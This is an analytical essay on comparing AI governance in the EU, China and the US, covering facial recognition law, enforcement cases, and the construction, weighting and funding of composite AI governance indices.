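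Police face searches show why ranking countries is hard. The searches help the police find suspects, and the rules on them protect everyone else from the police, so a lawyer who considers only one of these purposes has partly decided which country does better. Brand argues in *Conceptual Comparisons* that functionalism, which compares laws by the purposes they serve, dominates the field only for lack of a better alternative. It is still good enough for matching provisions that answer the same question.

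Suppose a camera in a public square films a woman, software matches her face to the wrong name, and the police detain her. In any country, an analyst can ask:

1. Whom do the rules bind?
2. Does the state bind itself?
3. Which security exemptions apply?
4. Who enforces the rules?
5. What can the woman do?

| Text | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Companies and public bodies | Applies since February 2025, with two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
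| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as police tools | Companies and public bodies | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Companies and state organs | In force since November 2021 |
| China, generative AI measures | Services offered to the public | In force since August 2023 |
| China, facial recognition measures | Anyone processing faces, except for research and algorithm training | In force since June 2025 |
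| China, labelling measures | AI content services, platforms, app stores, users | In force since September 2025 |
| US, Fourth Amendment | Every level of government, but not companies | In force, with or without AI |
| US, federal AI policy | Mostly federal agencies | Orders and memoranda, no general statute |
| US, state AI laws | Varies, often companies | Many in force, though Washington opposes some |

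### Whether the state binds itself

The AI Act's strictest rule for the state limits live facial recognition in public places. According to the Act's recitals (European Union, 2024), police may use it only to look for certain victims of crime and missing people, to counter a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions also apply only where a national law allows them. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes governments as free to decide whether to introduce the exceptions, so the ban is complete in a country that passes no such law.

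Searches of recorded footage face weaker rules for now. The Act classes them as high-risk and will usually require approval from a court or similar authority, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these rules. *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Shumaker, lists law enforcement among the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, police searches of recorded footage fall under the EU's older directive on police data, which allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary. An analyst working from the Act's 2024 text would therefore overstate what EU police have to do today. Regulation 2026/1744 also added bans on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital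 Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

China's Personal Information Protection Law explicitly covers state organs, which must stay within their legal powers, collect no more data than their duties require, and notify the people concerned unless secrecy rules apply or notice would impede the organs' work. Cameras in public places must serve public security and carry clear signs. The 2025 facial recognition measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, forbid organisations to make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method works as well. Anyone who stores the faces of at least 100,000 people must register with the provincial regulator. These are substantial limits on hotels, gyms and property managers. But the measures do not require the police to get outside approval, so in practice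 the police decide for themselves what public security requires.

Like China, the EU allows exceptions to notification: its directive on police data lets governments delay or omit notice to protect an investigation. Quoted alone, the two exceptions look nearly the same. But under the directive, a person whom the police refuse to inform can ask an independent data protection authority to check on her behalf, and can go to court. China has no independent authority that could make such a check.

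The broadest and oldest US rule is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company, but it said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. That left facial recognition largely to lower courts and legislatures. Montana, for example, requires a warrant for most police face searches. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to provide testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, but senior officials can grant waivers and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue.

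Unlike the Constitution, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 restricts companies but exempts state and local government. It lets people claim $1,000 to $5,000 from a company that scans their faces without consent. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, forbids public bodies to use AI for social scoring. The original bill was much broader, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the final version dropped most duties on private firms. A December 2025 federal executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it exempts some areas, including child safety and the states' own purchasing.

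China's rules on generative AI mainly bind companies. They apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that use a model only internally, so they don't cover an agency's own analysis tool. A service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. The labelling measures require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden data that identifies the provider. The AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act also require marking, so all three places have a rule against deception by synthetic media. In China, the hidden data also helps the authorities trace who produced a banned image. An analyst using the functional method can easily overlook this second use, because the method starts with naming one problem.

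### Security exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the recital justifying this exclusion extends it to private contractors. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, warns that police could escape the limits on live recognition by classifying the search for a terrorism suspect at a large event as a national security matter. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that EU law applies when a security measure imposes duties on private firms. If the court follows those rulings, the exclusion will be narrower than the Act's text suggests.

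Unlike EU law, China's privacy law does not exclude security agencies, so comparing the texts alone would wrongly rank China above the EU on this question. A legislature needs to exclude security agencies only if someone could otherwise apply the law to them, and in China the party directs every body that might. The Chinese law's secrecy exception has much the same effect as an exclusion, since people who never receive notice don't know they have grounds to complain.

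American law has a similar effect through its rules on who may sue. The 2025 memorandum does not cover national security systems. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a 2008 surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications, which people under secret surveillance can rarely prove.

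### Who enforces, and what a harmed person can do

EU countries can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, but each country decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies. The woman in the example could complain to a data protection authority and sue the police for compensation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover for a serious breach of the privacy law. If a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the regulator order a correction, and the officials responsible face discipline. Someone suing a company would be in a fairly strong position, because the company has to prove that it was not at fault. People can also sue the police under China's administrative litigation law, and prosecutors can bring cases in the public interest, but neither route is independent of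 the Communist Party.

In the United States, she would have no national data protection authority to complain to. She could sue the city and its officers under an 1871 civil rights statute, but officers are immune unless they violated a clearly established right, and rights are seldom clearly established for new technology.

### What datasets of legal texts count

Several teams convert such texts into data, and their comparisons depend heavily on which texts they count. Stanford HAI counts AI-related bills that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025, and gets 25 for the United States, 17 for South Korea and 1 for China. But the three Chinese AI measures in the table are ministry regulations that no legislature voted on, so the count for China leaves out at least two of them. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, lists 131 American instruments and 27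 Chinese ones. It also treats China's generative AI measures as one of only three comprehensive AI laws in the world as of January 2025, alongside those of the EU and Peru. Its database includes initiatives by companies and non-profits, which raises the totals of countries that have many of both.

Keyword searches also miss relevant laws. Stanford HAI's tracker of American state laws, which counted 150 new ones in 2025, includes only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". It therefore omits the Illinois biometric law, which refers to scans of "face geometry" and has probably cost AI companies more than most laws that mention AI.

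Counts of AI rules also don't distinguish rules that restrict AI from rules that loosen restrictions. Stanford HAI recorded 58 federal AI regulations in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. Its examples include the order that replaced President Biden's AI order and told agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under it. A repeal can therefore raise the total as much as a new restriction. Stanford HAI also lists Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict AI, among prominent state AI laws. However, the report cautions that volume does not measure significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

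AGORA is an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its annotators note whether each document is in force and tag the risks it addresses, the tools it uses (such as disclosure or evaluation) and the sectors it covers. A researcher can then search for every document that requires an impact assessment, whatever its title. The collection leans strongly towards American documents, so its totals by country mostly reflect where its staff have looked.

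In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded individual provisions instead of whole documents. The sample excludes the United States and China but includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as well as Germany and Brazil, so a single codebook had to fit different political systems. The team searched each jurisdiction for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding, to distinguish places with no rule from places nobody had searched.

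Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide instruments covering every area but no binding law in any of them. A comparison that only checked whether provisions exist would rate both the same as the EU, so the results of AI indices depend heavily on how they score non-binding rules.

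Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on the AI Act to build their framework, which partly explains the EU's complete coverage. Anyone who extended the codebook to China would have to add the tools that Chinese regulators rely on, such as algorithm registration, or China would lose points for having a different system. The team left out defence and national security because governments often do not publish those rules, so a rule may exist even if researchers cannot find it. That was sensible, but it excludes the area where states most often exempt themselves. They also left out court rulings, so their method would miss *Carpenter* if someone applied it to the United States.

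### The gap between text and practice

David Law and Mila Versteeg measured how far governments keep their written promises in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, describe the procedure. Law and Versteeg coded 15 rights in 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010. They then rated how well each country respected each right in practice, from 0 to 1, mostly with an existing set of human rights ratings. The score counts only the rights that the constitution promises:

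Score = (sum of the practice ratings for the promised rights) ÷ (number of promised rights)

A country that promises ten rights and fully respects four scores 0.4, while one that promises two and respects both scores 1, even if it violates the thirteen it did not promise. Law wrote in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012) that countries that promise little do not score too badly, however they behave. Sudan ranked worst, followed by Zimbabwe.

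China shows how the score can mislead. *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* (Albert 2013) reports that Law and Versteeg placed China's constitution among the 25 worst sham constitutions in 1986. By 2006 it had moved from that list to the list of the 25 weakest constitutions, which promise little and deliver little. A reader who saw only the first list might have thought that China had become much freer.

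The practice ratings had weaknesses too. Law and Versteeg needed five sources for them and had to make judgements such as how high life expectancy must be to show that a state honours a right to health. Gutmann and colleagues used one source for constitutional rules and one for practice, and compared 14 rules across 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. In their data, democracies comply with these rules more than other regimes do, and military dictatorships comply least. But the practice ratings come from V-Dem's experts, so relating them to V-Dem's regime types is partly circular.

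Chilton and Versteeg (2025) studied constitutions adopted between 1946 and 2018 and found that rights were less well protected in practice under those that listed many rights than under those that listed fewer. If AI rules follow the same pattern, the number of AI rights a country grants would be a poor guide to how it treats people. Nobody has shown that they do, and some AI rules may be easier to carry out. For example, an agency can usually enforce a duty to label images more easily than a government can deliver a right to health.

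For AI, the share of promises kept would tend to favour the United States, where federal law promises little about facial recognition, over the EU, which promises a lot and will break some of its promises. Publishing the number of promises alongside the share kept would correct for this.

### What happened when someone broke the rules

Companies lose cases in all three places. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told its annual pass holders to register their faces, and Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his facial and fingerprint data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. Chinese regulators also act on a much larger scale. The Cyberspace Administration said in June 2025 that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses such as "undressing" apps and unregistered services.

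European regulators have found it harder to collect from Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search database from photos on the internet. The French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities each fined it between €20 million and €30.5 million under data protection law. The privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, says the authorities found no way to enforce the penalties. The AI Act now bans building such databases by untargeted scraping, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still covers providers outside the EU, but fines remain hard to collect from a company with no European office. In Illinois, where private plaintiffs can sue, Clearview agreed to a settlement that gave them a stake in the company worth about $50 million.

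Other American rules have had little effect, so weak enforcement is not confined to autocracies. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. The state comptroller later reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

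The three systems differ more sharply in cases against public bodies. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based on face matches alone. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, partly because software that flagged risky childcare benefit applications had used nationality as an indicator.

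China has also enforced rules against state bodies. In 2021 its top prosecutors' office published model cases on personal information, including one in which prosecutors in Le'an county, Jiangxi, pressed local authorities to fix official disclosures that exposed residents' personal details. That case concerned careless publication, though, and the residents did not need to win a lawsuit against the police.

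A better test came in June 2022, when officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, including people who had come to the city to demand their frozen savings. A red code barred its holder from travelling. This was a clear misuse of data by state bodies, seven months after the privacy law took effect. After a national outcry, the city's disciplinary body punished five officials, but this depended on their superiors' willingness to act, whereas Williams could take Detroit to court without anyone's permission.

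EU membership does not guarantee enforcement either. In March 2025 Hungary, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, let its police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Attending one was a minor offence, far below the AI Act's threshold of a four-year maximum sentence. Rights groups called the Hungarian measure a breach of the Act, but the threshold applies only to live recognition, and it was debatable whether a system that matched still images counted as live. The march went ahead in June with well over 100,000 people, and the police later said they would not fine the marchers.

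## What AI governance indices count, and who makes them

Most rankings of AI governance come from a composite index, a single score that a team calculates by putting many indicators on one scale, weighting them and combining them. The indicators and weights, usually listed in an annex, reflect the team's idea of good governance. Five current indices cover both democracies and authoritarian states.

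| Index | Maker and money | Size | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa, with Canadian and British public money and a grant from the Inter-American Development Bank | 135 countries, 38 indicators | Whether governments are putting human-rights-based AI governance in place |
| AGILE Index 2025 | Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing institutes, with national and city funds | 40 countries, 43 indicators | Whether governance keeps up with AI development |
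| AI and Democratic Values Index 2026 | Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit | 90 countries, 12 metrics | How far AI policy agrees with democratic values |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights, a British consultancy | 195 governments | How ready governments are to use AI |
| Global AI Governance Index 2026 | Fudan-based centre with central and Shanghai government backing | 40 economies, 37 indicators | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability |

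### The Global Index on Responsible AI

A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators gathered the evidence for this index, mostly public documents in their original languages. A researcher in each country filled in the survey, a regional supervisor and an independent reviewer checked it, and a central team compared the answers across countries. They assessed 376 policy frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil-society initiatives. The evidence stops at 30 September 2025, so the index does not cover the American executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws.

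Most of a country's score comes from 17 policy topics, such as human oversight, children's rights and public procurement. Adeleke and colleagues give each topic up to 22 points. Up to 16 are for the government's policy frameworks, which can be anything from laws to guidelines, and up to 6 are for its programmes, at two points each. Of the 16 framework points, 12 depend on the type of document. A binding law gets all 12, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. A non-binding document gets only one point less than a binding one of the same type. The other four framework points are for covering all sectors, consulting stakeholders, arranging for implementation and covering the whole topic.

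Two adjustments concern whether rules apply to the state itself. A framework that exempts defence and security loses 10% of its points. A framework loses half its points if it is a country's only one on the topic and binds only companies or only the state.

Two invented countries, scored on human oversight, show how a strategy that nobody can enforce can score slightly higher on this scale than a law that people can enforce in court. The first country has a binding law that covers every sector and the whole topic, with public consultation and an implementing body but no monitoring. The law earns 12 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 15.5 points, reduced to 13.95 because it exempts the armed forces and the security services. Two government programmes add 4, for a total of 17.95. The second country has only a non-binding strategy, which also covers every sector and the whole topic, followed a public consultation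 and exempts nobody. Its implementing body, plan, budget and monitoring together earn one point. The strategy earns 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 14 points, and two programmes bring the total to 18.

The security multiplier is sensible, since national security is where states most often exempt themselves, but its effect is small. A country whose every framework contained the exemption would lose at most about 4.4 points out of 100. The multiplier also counts only exemptions written into the text. The EU's AI Act explicitly excludes national security, so it triggers the deduction. A government whose rules don't mention the security services avoids the deduction, even if its courts would never apply the rules to them.

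The halving rule also has a gap, because it does not apply when a country has two frameworks on a topic. The team assumes they complement each other. A government with one regulation that binds only companies, worth 14 points, gets 7. If it adds a second such regulation, also worth 14, it gets the average of the two, which is 14, although neither binds the state.

The team then combines three pillars:

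Raw score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

Final score = raw score × penalty

The penalty multiplier is 1 if researchers documented no unacceptable uses of AI by the government, 0.96 for one, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. A country with 50 for policy, 40 for civil society and 80 for enabling conditions has a raw score of 30 + 4 + 24 = 58, and two documented uses reduce it to 53.9.

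Civil society engagement covers what non-governmental organisations do about AI and whether the government gives them a role in AI policy. The team gave this pillar a low weight partly because the data vary so much between countries. As a result, a state that allows no independent organisations loses at most 10 points.

The enabling conditions are 15 indicators produced by other organisations, and they bring general judgements about a country's politics into the index. They include two V-Dem measures (egalitarian democracy, and how far civil society and the media can hold a government to account), the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator, and World Justice Project scores for labour rights and access to public information. V-Dem contributes 4% of the raw score, the rule-of-law indicator 3% and the World Justice Project 5%. About 12 points out of 100 therefore depend directly on how outside raters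 see a country's institutions, and an analyst who uses the index to study the effect of regime type should remove them first. An indicator's weight within this pillar also depends on how many others are grouped with it, so the share of electricity from low-carbon sources counts as much as the rule of law.

Where an outside source has no figure for a country, the team usually fills in the average of countries in the same region and income group. Turkmenistan was missing 4 of the 15 indicators. The method is standard, but it can give a closed state the group's average on an indicator where the state may be much worse.

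For the penalty, researchers looked for seven types of government use: biometric surveillance, misuse in policing and criminal justice, social scoring, cyberattacks, disinformation or influence operations, weapons or use in armed conflict, and discriminatory public services. They recorded at most one case of each type per country, and 35 countries received a penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on scale, so a government that tracks faces across a whole country has one case and loses 4%, while one with four small pilots of different types loses 10%.

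The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers governments and excludes companies' conduct. Many of its findings are unflattering to rich democracies as well as poor autocracies. The average score is about 35 out of 100. Where a framework is active, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and fewer than one in five countries require the government to disclose its algorithmic systems.

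### The AGILE Index

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, for 14 countries on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". The 2025 edition has four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Zeng and colleagues average the dimensions within each pillar and then the four pillars, so AI development makes up a quarter of the total. That pillar covers publications, researchers, patents, large AI systems, data centres, supercomputers and private investment. For most of these, the team averages a country's score for the total with its score per person or relative to GDP. Including totals helps very large countries.

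The AGILE total score does not really follow the index's founding principle that governance should match AI development. Under that principle, a country with more advanced AI would need stronger governance to get the same score. In the total, advanced AI instead adds points, which can make up for missing rules. The team does apply the principle elsewhere in the report, where it describes Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as countries whose governance tools lag behind their AI. For a reader interested in governance, that classification and the separate pillar scores are more useful than the overall rank.

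Averaging also gives some indicators a surprising weight. The environment pillar has only two dimensions, and one of them is a single indicator, the number of recorded AI incidents. That indicator determines 12.5% of the total score, and more incidents mean a lower score. AI legislation, one of seven dimensions in the instruments pillar, determines about 3.6%. A free press that reports many AI failures can therefore lower a country's score more than having no AI law.

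The effectiveness pillar includes what the team calls social acceptance. This is measured partly through an Ipsos survey, with questions on, among other things, whether AI products excite people and whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their data. Trust can result from good governance, but it can also come from never hearing about failures, and a wary public may have good reason for its caution. Zeng and colleagues find that trust and optimism tend to be higher in poorer countries, and they name China among the most positive and the United States among the more cautious.

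This matters for their explanation that China overtook the United States mainly because American policy became more lenient, for example with the repeal of President Biden's AI order. Under their rules, a country gets 100 for a general AI law or order in force and 50 for one in preparation. That indicator is a third of the legislation dimension, so a fall from 100 to 50 lowers the total score by roughly 0.6 points. China was still drafting a general law and should also have got 50, so the same rule seems to apply to both countries. But the methodology annex still lists the United States as an example of a country that scores 100, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

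Other changes may have mattered as much. The 2025 edition added indicators for public trust in AI and for positive or neutral expectations about its use, which together carry 2.5% of the total. A 40-point gap between two countries on these indicators would put them a full point apart in the total, a larger effect than the repeal had. None of the 43 indicators measures whether policy is "consistent and stable", the quality the team credits for China's rise, so that phrase does not describe how China earned its points.

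Some of the choices work against China, and a team that only wanted to flatter Beijing could have avoided them. The team measures public discussion of AI with Google Trends, although Google's search engine is blocked in mainland China. It also uses the World Bank's governance ratings in its measure of general readiness, on which China ranks towards the lower end of the 40 countries.

### Democratic values, readiness and inclusiveness

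CAIDP's index starts from international commitments. CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg (2026), presented the newest edition in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*. Its 12 metrics include whether a country has endorsed and implemented the OECD's AI principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whether the public can take part in making AI policy, and whether there is an independent AI agency. A country scores on four of the 12 by endorsing a text. One of these texts is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding international treaty on AI, which any country may join.

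The index sorts countries into five tiers. The 2026 edition moved the United States down to the third tier, citing the repeal of the Biden order and the retreat from international commitments, and put China in the fourth with Russia and India. Rotenberg adds that a country that excludes civil society cannot reach the top tier, whatever else it does. This rule is much stricter than the 10% weight in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

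CAIDP's treatment of Canada is a good case for the reversal test. Rotenberg lists the country's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the reasons for Canada's place in the top tier, but says in the same presentation that the bill failed to pass Parliament. He also cites existing strengths, such as privacy law and binding rules on automated decisions by federal agencies, which are real and may well justify the ranking on their own. But if a failed bill counts in Canada's favour, the many failed AI bills in the US Congress should count for the United States too.

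The Oxford Insights index estimates how prepared a government is to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition has six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. A government can score well while using AI for almost any purpose. In 2020, the firm also ranked 34 countries on responsible use in a separate sub-index. The United States led the main ranking that year but came in the lower half of the sub-index, and China came near the bottom.

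Half of the score in the Fudan-based team's index comes from inclusiveness and sustainability, which the team presents as its original contribution. The index counts open-weight models, help with digital infrastructure, and the number of languages models handle. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance says that China comes first on 12 of the 37 indicators and that its results show a "Chinese approach to AI governance" that others can learn from.

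Access for poorer countries is a reasonable concern that Western indices mostly neglect, but the choice of indicators favors China. By Zeng and colleagues' count, China produced about half of the influential open models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and the United States produced a quarter. It is debatable whether releasing a model's weights counts as governance, since the developer gives up control over how people use the model. A team worried mainly about misuse could reasonably have scored the same release as a risk.

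### What the scores leave out

None of the five indices fully covers military AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest, because it deducts points for defence exemptions and has a penalty category for weapons and armed conflict. On military AI, the AGILE Index counts only whether a country joined the declarations of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea led. A government can sign those declarations without publishing anything about how its forces choose targets.

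The indices also mostly leave out security agencies. AGILE has no indicator for what they do, and none of CAIDP's 12 metrics deals with them specifically. This omission helps both the United States and China, which have large agencies whose use of AI is secret. Countries like Norway, which have less to hide, benefit less, so the omission probably narrows the gap in scores between the big powers and everyone else.

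Leaving out companies' behaviour also affects countries unevenly, because most of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese. When one of them releases an unsafe product, the scores change only indirectly, for example through AGILE's incident count. An index of national rules could therefore rate a country highly for its laws even if its companies ignored them, as New York employers did with the city's audit rule.

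AI governance indices give little weight to how a country's AI industry affects people abroad. The Global Index on Responsible AI penalises the government that runs an abusive system but not the country whose firms sold it. If an American company pays people in Kenya by the task to label training images, the index assesses labour protections in Kenyan policy, and the American score stays the same. The Fudan-based index counts foreigners only as recipients of models and infrastructure. Scoring the harm that exports do would require data on who sold what to whom, which no index team collects systematically.

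Adeleke and colleagues count only frameworks from national or federal governments, and Zeng and colleagues also exclude state and provincial laws. Both treat the EU's AI Act as if each member state had passed it, so Spain gets full credit for an EU law while the United States gets none for the laws of California or Texas. The same rule excludes the AI regulations of Shanghai and Shenzhen. Including state laws can affect a country's ranking. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that they may explain why the United States remained mid-table in one prominent index of democratic AI policy.

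Excluding state laws is defensible, because a Texas law does not protect someone in Ohio. But a national rule that applies only to some sectors still earns points, and a state law covering nearly 40 million Californians reaches more people than most national ones. Weighting each law by the share of the population it covers would treat Spain and California the same way.

### How far the indices agree

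The indices often put different countries at the top. The Fudan-based team places eight economies in its first two tiers, but only France, Germany and the United Kingdom are among the top 20 in the Global Index on Responsible AI. India, another of the eight, is 46th. Rotenberg lists Japan in CAIDP's top tier, while Adeleke and colleagues rank it 24th.

Some disagreement between the indices is to be expected because they measure different things, so it is a mistake to cite any one of them as "the" ranking of AI governance. But some may be meant to measure the same thing, and if their results differ, at least one of them is wrong.

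Comparing individual parts of the indices could separate these causes, which comparing total scores cannot do. Adeleke and colleagues' AI policy pillar and Zeng and colleagues' governance instruments pillar both record which laws, strategies and assessments a government has adopted. If the two pillars gave the same countries very different scores, the likely reasons would be coding rules, dates or mistakes, and a researcher could check the documents to find out which. Similar scores would be only mildly reassuring, since both teams look for published texts and would miss the same secret ones.

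Averaging the indices doesn't solve the problem either. An average of readiness, democratic commitments and patents has no definite meaning, much like Sartori's cat-dogs. It also hides the differences between a country's scores, which are more useful to know.

### Who pays, and who wrote the yardstick

The AGILE Index received Chinese public money from a national science and technology programme and Beijing's municipal science commission. Its chief scientist, Yi Zeng, sits on the national expert committee on AI governance that issued China's AI principles and ethical norms, and the index awards points for having such principles. The Fudan-based team presented its results at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the Chinese government uses to promote its AI diplomacy. China Daily reported the next day that the results showed China's distinct approach to AI development.

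Western governments also fund AI governance indices. The Global Index on Responsible AI received its main grant from a joint programme of Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. Both governments promote rights-based AI governance abroad, so they have an interest in an index that treats it as the standard. The results do not appear to favour the funders, though. The United Kingdom came 7th, but Canada came 25th. South Africa, where the index's makers are based, came 77th. The team states that governments had no say in whether their country was included.

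CAIDP campaigns for some of what it measures. It helped draft the Council of Europe treaty and campaigned for it, and *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) names global adoption of the treaty as an aim of CAIDP's work. Many of the people who write the country reports are participants in CAIDP's own training courses, more than 1,000 of them for *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). This doesn't make a country's tier wrong, but a reader who thinks the treaty is weak, or that a country can protect people equally well without signing it, has reason to discount the metric that rewards signing.

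Zeng has a similar tie to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. He was a member of the expert group that drafted it, and his team matches its indicators to the Recommendation's articles. People who know a text well enough to measure compliance with it have often helped to write it. A sensible precaution is to have the indicators reviewed by someone who opposed the text or had no part in writing it.

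Oxford Insights has a commercial interest in the governments its index ranks, because they include clients and potential clients of its AI advisory business. The index has also long given credit for having a national AI strategy, which consultancies help governments write. There is no public evidence that this interest has changed a score, but a similar arrangement caused trouble at the World Bank.

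### The precedent of Doing Business

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank, and some set targets for it. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report after staff reported irregular changes to the data. A review that December found that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. It also found that in the 2020 edition Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd, not 62nd, and Azerbaijan 28th, not 34th.

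The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's September 2021 report described Chinese officials complaining about their country's rank while the Bank was negotiating a capital increase in which China's support mattered. Senior managers looked for ways to raise China's score and considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's. Staff eventually changed China's figures for starting a business, legal rights in credit and paying taxes, and its rank stayed at 78th. In the Saudi case, the investigators thought the likely motive was to reward a country that bought a lot of advisory services from the Bank.

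WilmerHale attributed part of the pressure in the Chinese case to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and by 2021 head of the International Monetary Fund. She rejected the findings, and the Fund's board judged that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on the day the findings came out.

In this episode, an authoritarian government complained and an international institution under mostly Western leadership gave way, while the methodology looked neutral throughout. Checking only the funding or the published formula would have revealed nothing wrong. The changes were small, came late, and affected the data of single countries.

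No similar manipulation of an AI index is publicly known, but the teams guard against it in different ways. Adeleke and colleagues keep an archived copy of the evidence and a log of every comment, revision and approval. They also publish their data and scoring guidance, so an outsider can recompute a country's score. Zeng and colleagues publish their sources and formulas and offer supporting data on a website. CAIDP invites corrections by email, which helps catch mistakes but also gives governments a private way to complain. Publishing who asked for each change, and whether the editors accepted it, would make this process much safer.

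## How far a ranking depends on its makers' choices

World Bank staff changed some countries' rankings in *Doing Business* by altering the data. An index team can also change a country's rank substantially without altering the data, by choosing how to scale, weight and average the indicators. Every team has to make these choices, and most make them in good faith. Readers need to know which results would hold if another team had made different, reasonable choices.

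The standard manual for building such indexes is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers scaling, weighting and averaging, and then sensitivity analysis, in which the team recalculates the index under other plausible choices and records which countries change rank.

### Scaling, weighting and averaging

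Indicators come in different units, so a team first converts them to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. The most common method is min-max scaling:

Score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

With this formula, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the sample. Suppose a rule-of-law measure runs from −2 in the worst country to 2 in the best. A country rated 0.5 scores 62.5. If the team leaves out the worst performers, so that the lowest value becomes −1, the score drops to 50, although the country's courts have not changed. Adding a few very repressive states to a sample therefore raises the scores of middling countries.

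Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, avoid this problem for AI policy by dividing a country's points by the 22 available, but they use min-max scaling for the outside data on matters such as democracy and the rule of law.

The weights in a weighted average determine how many points on one measure make up for a point lost on another, though people tend to read them as measures of importance. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives AI policy 60% and civil society engagement 10%, so one point of policy makes up for six points of civil society. A government whose civil society score fell from 60 to 0 could keep the same overall score by gaining ten points for policy.

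Statistics cannot show whether that trade-off is fair. For the first edition, members of the index's core team each divided 100 points among the pillars, considering relevance and the quality of the data. Government frameworks and actions got 80% of the weight and non-state actors got 20%. The second edition has different pillars but still assumes that government policy matters most.

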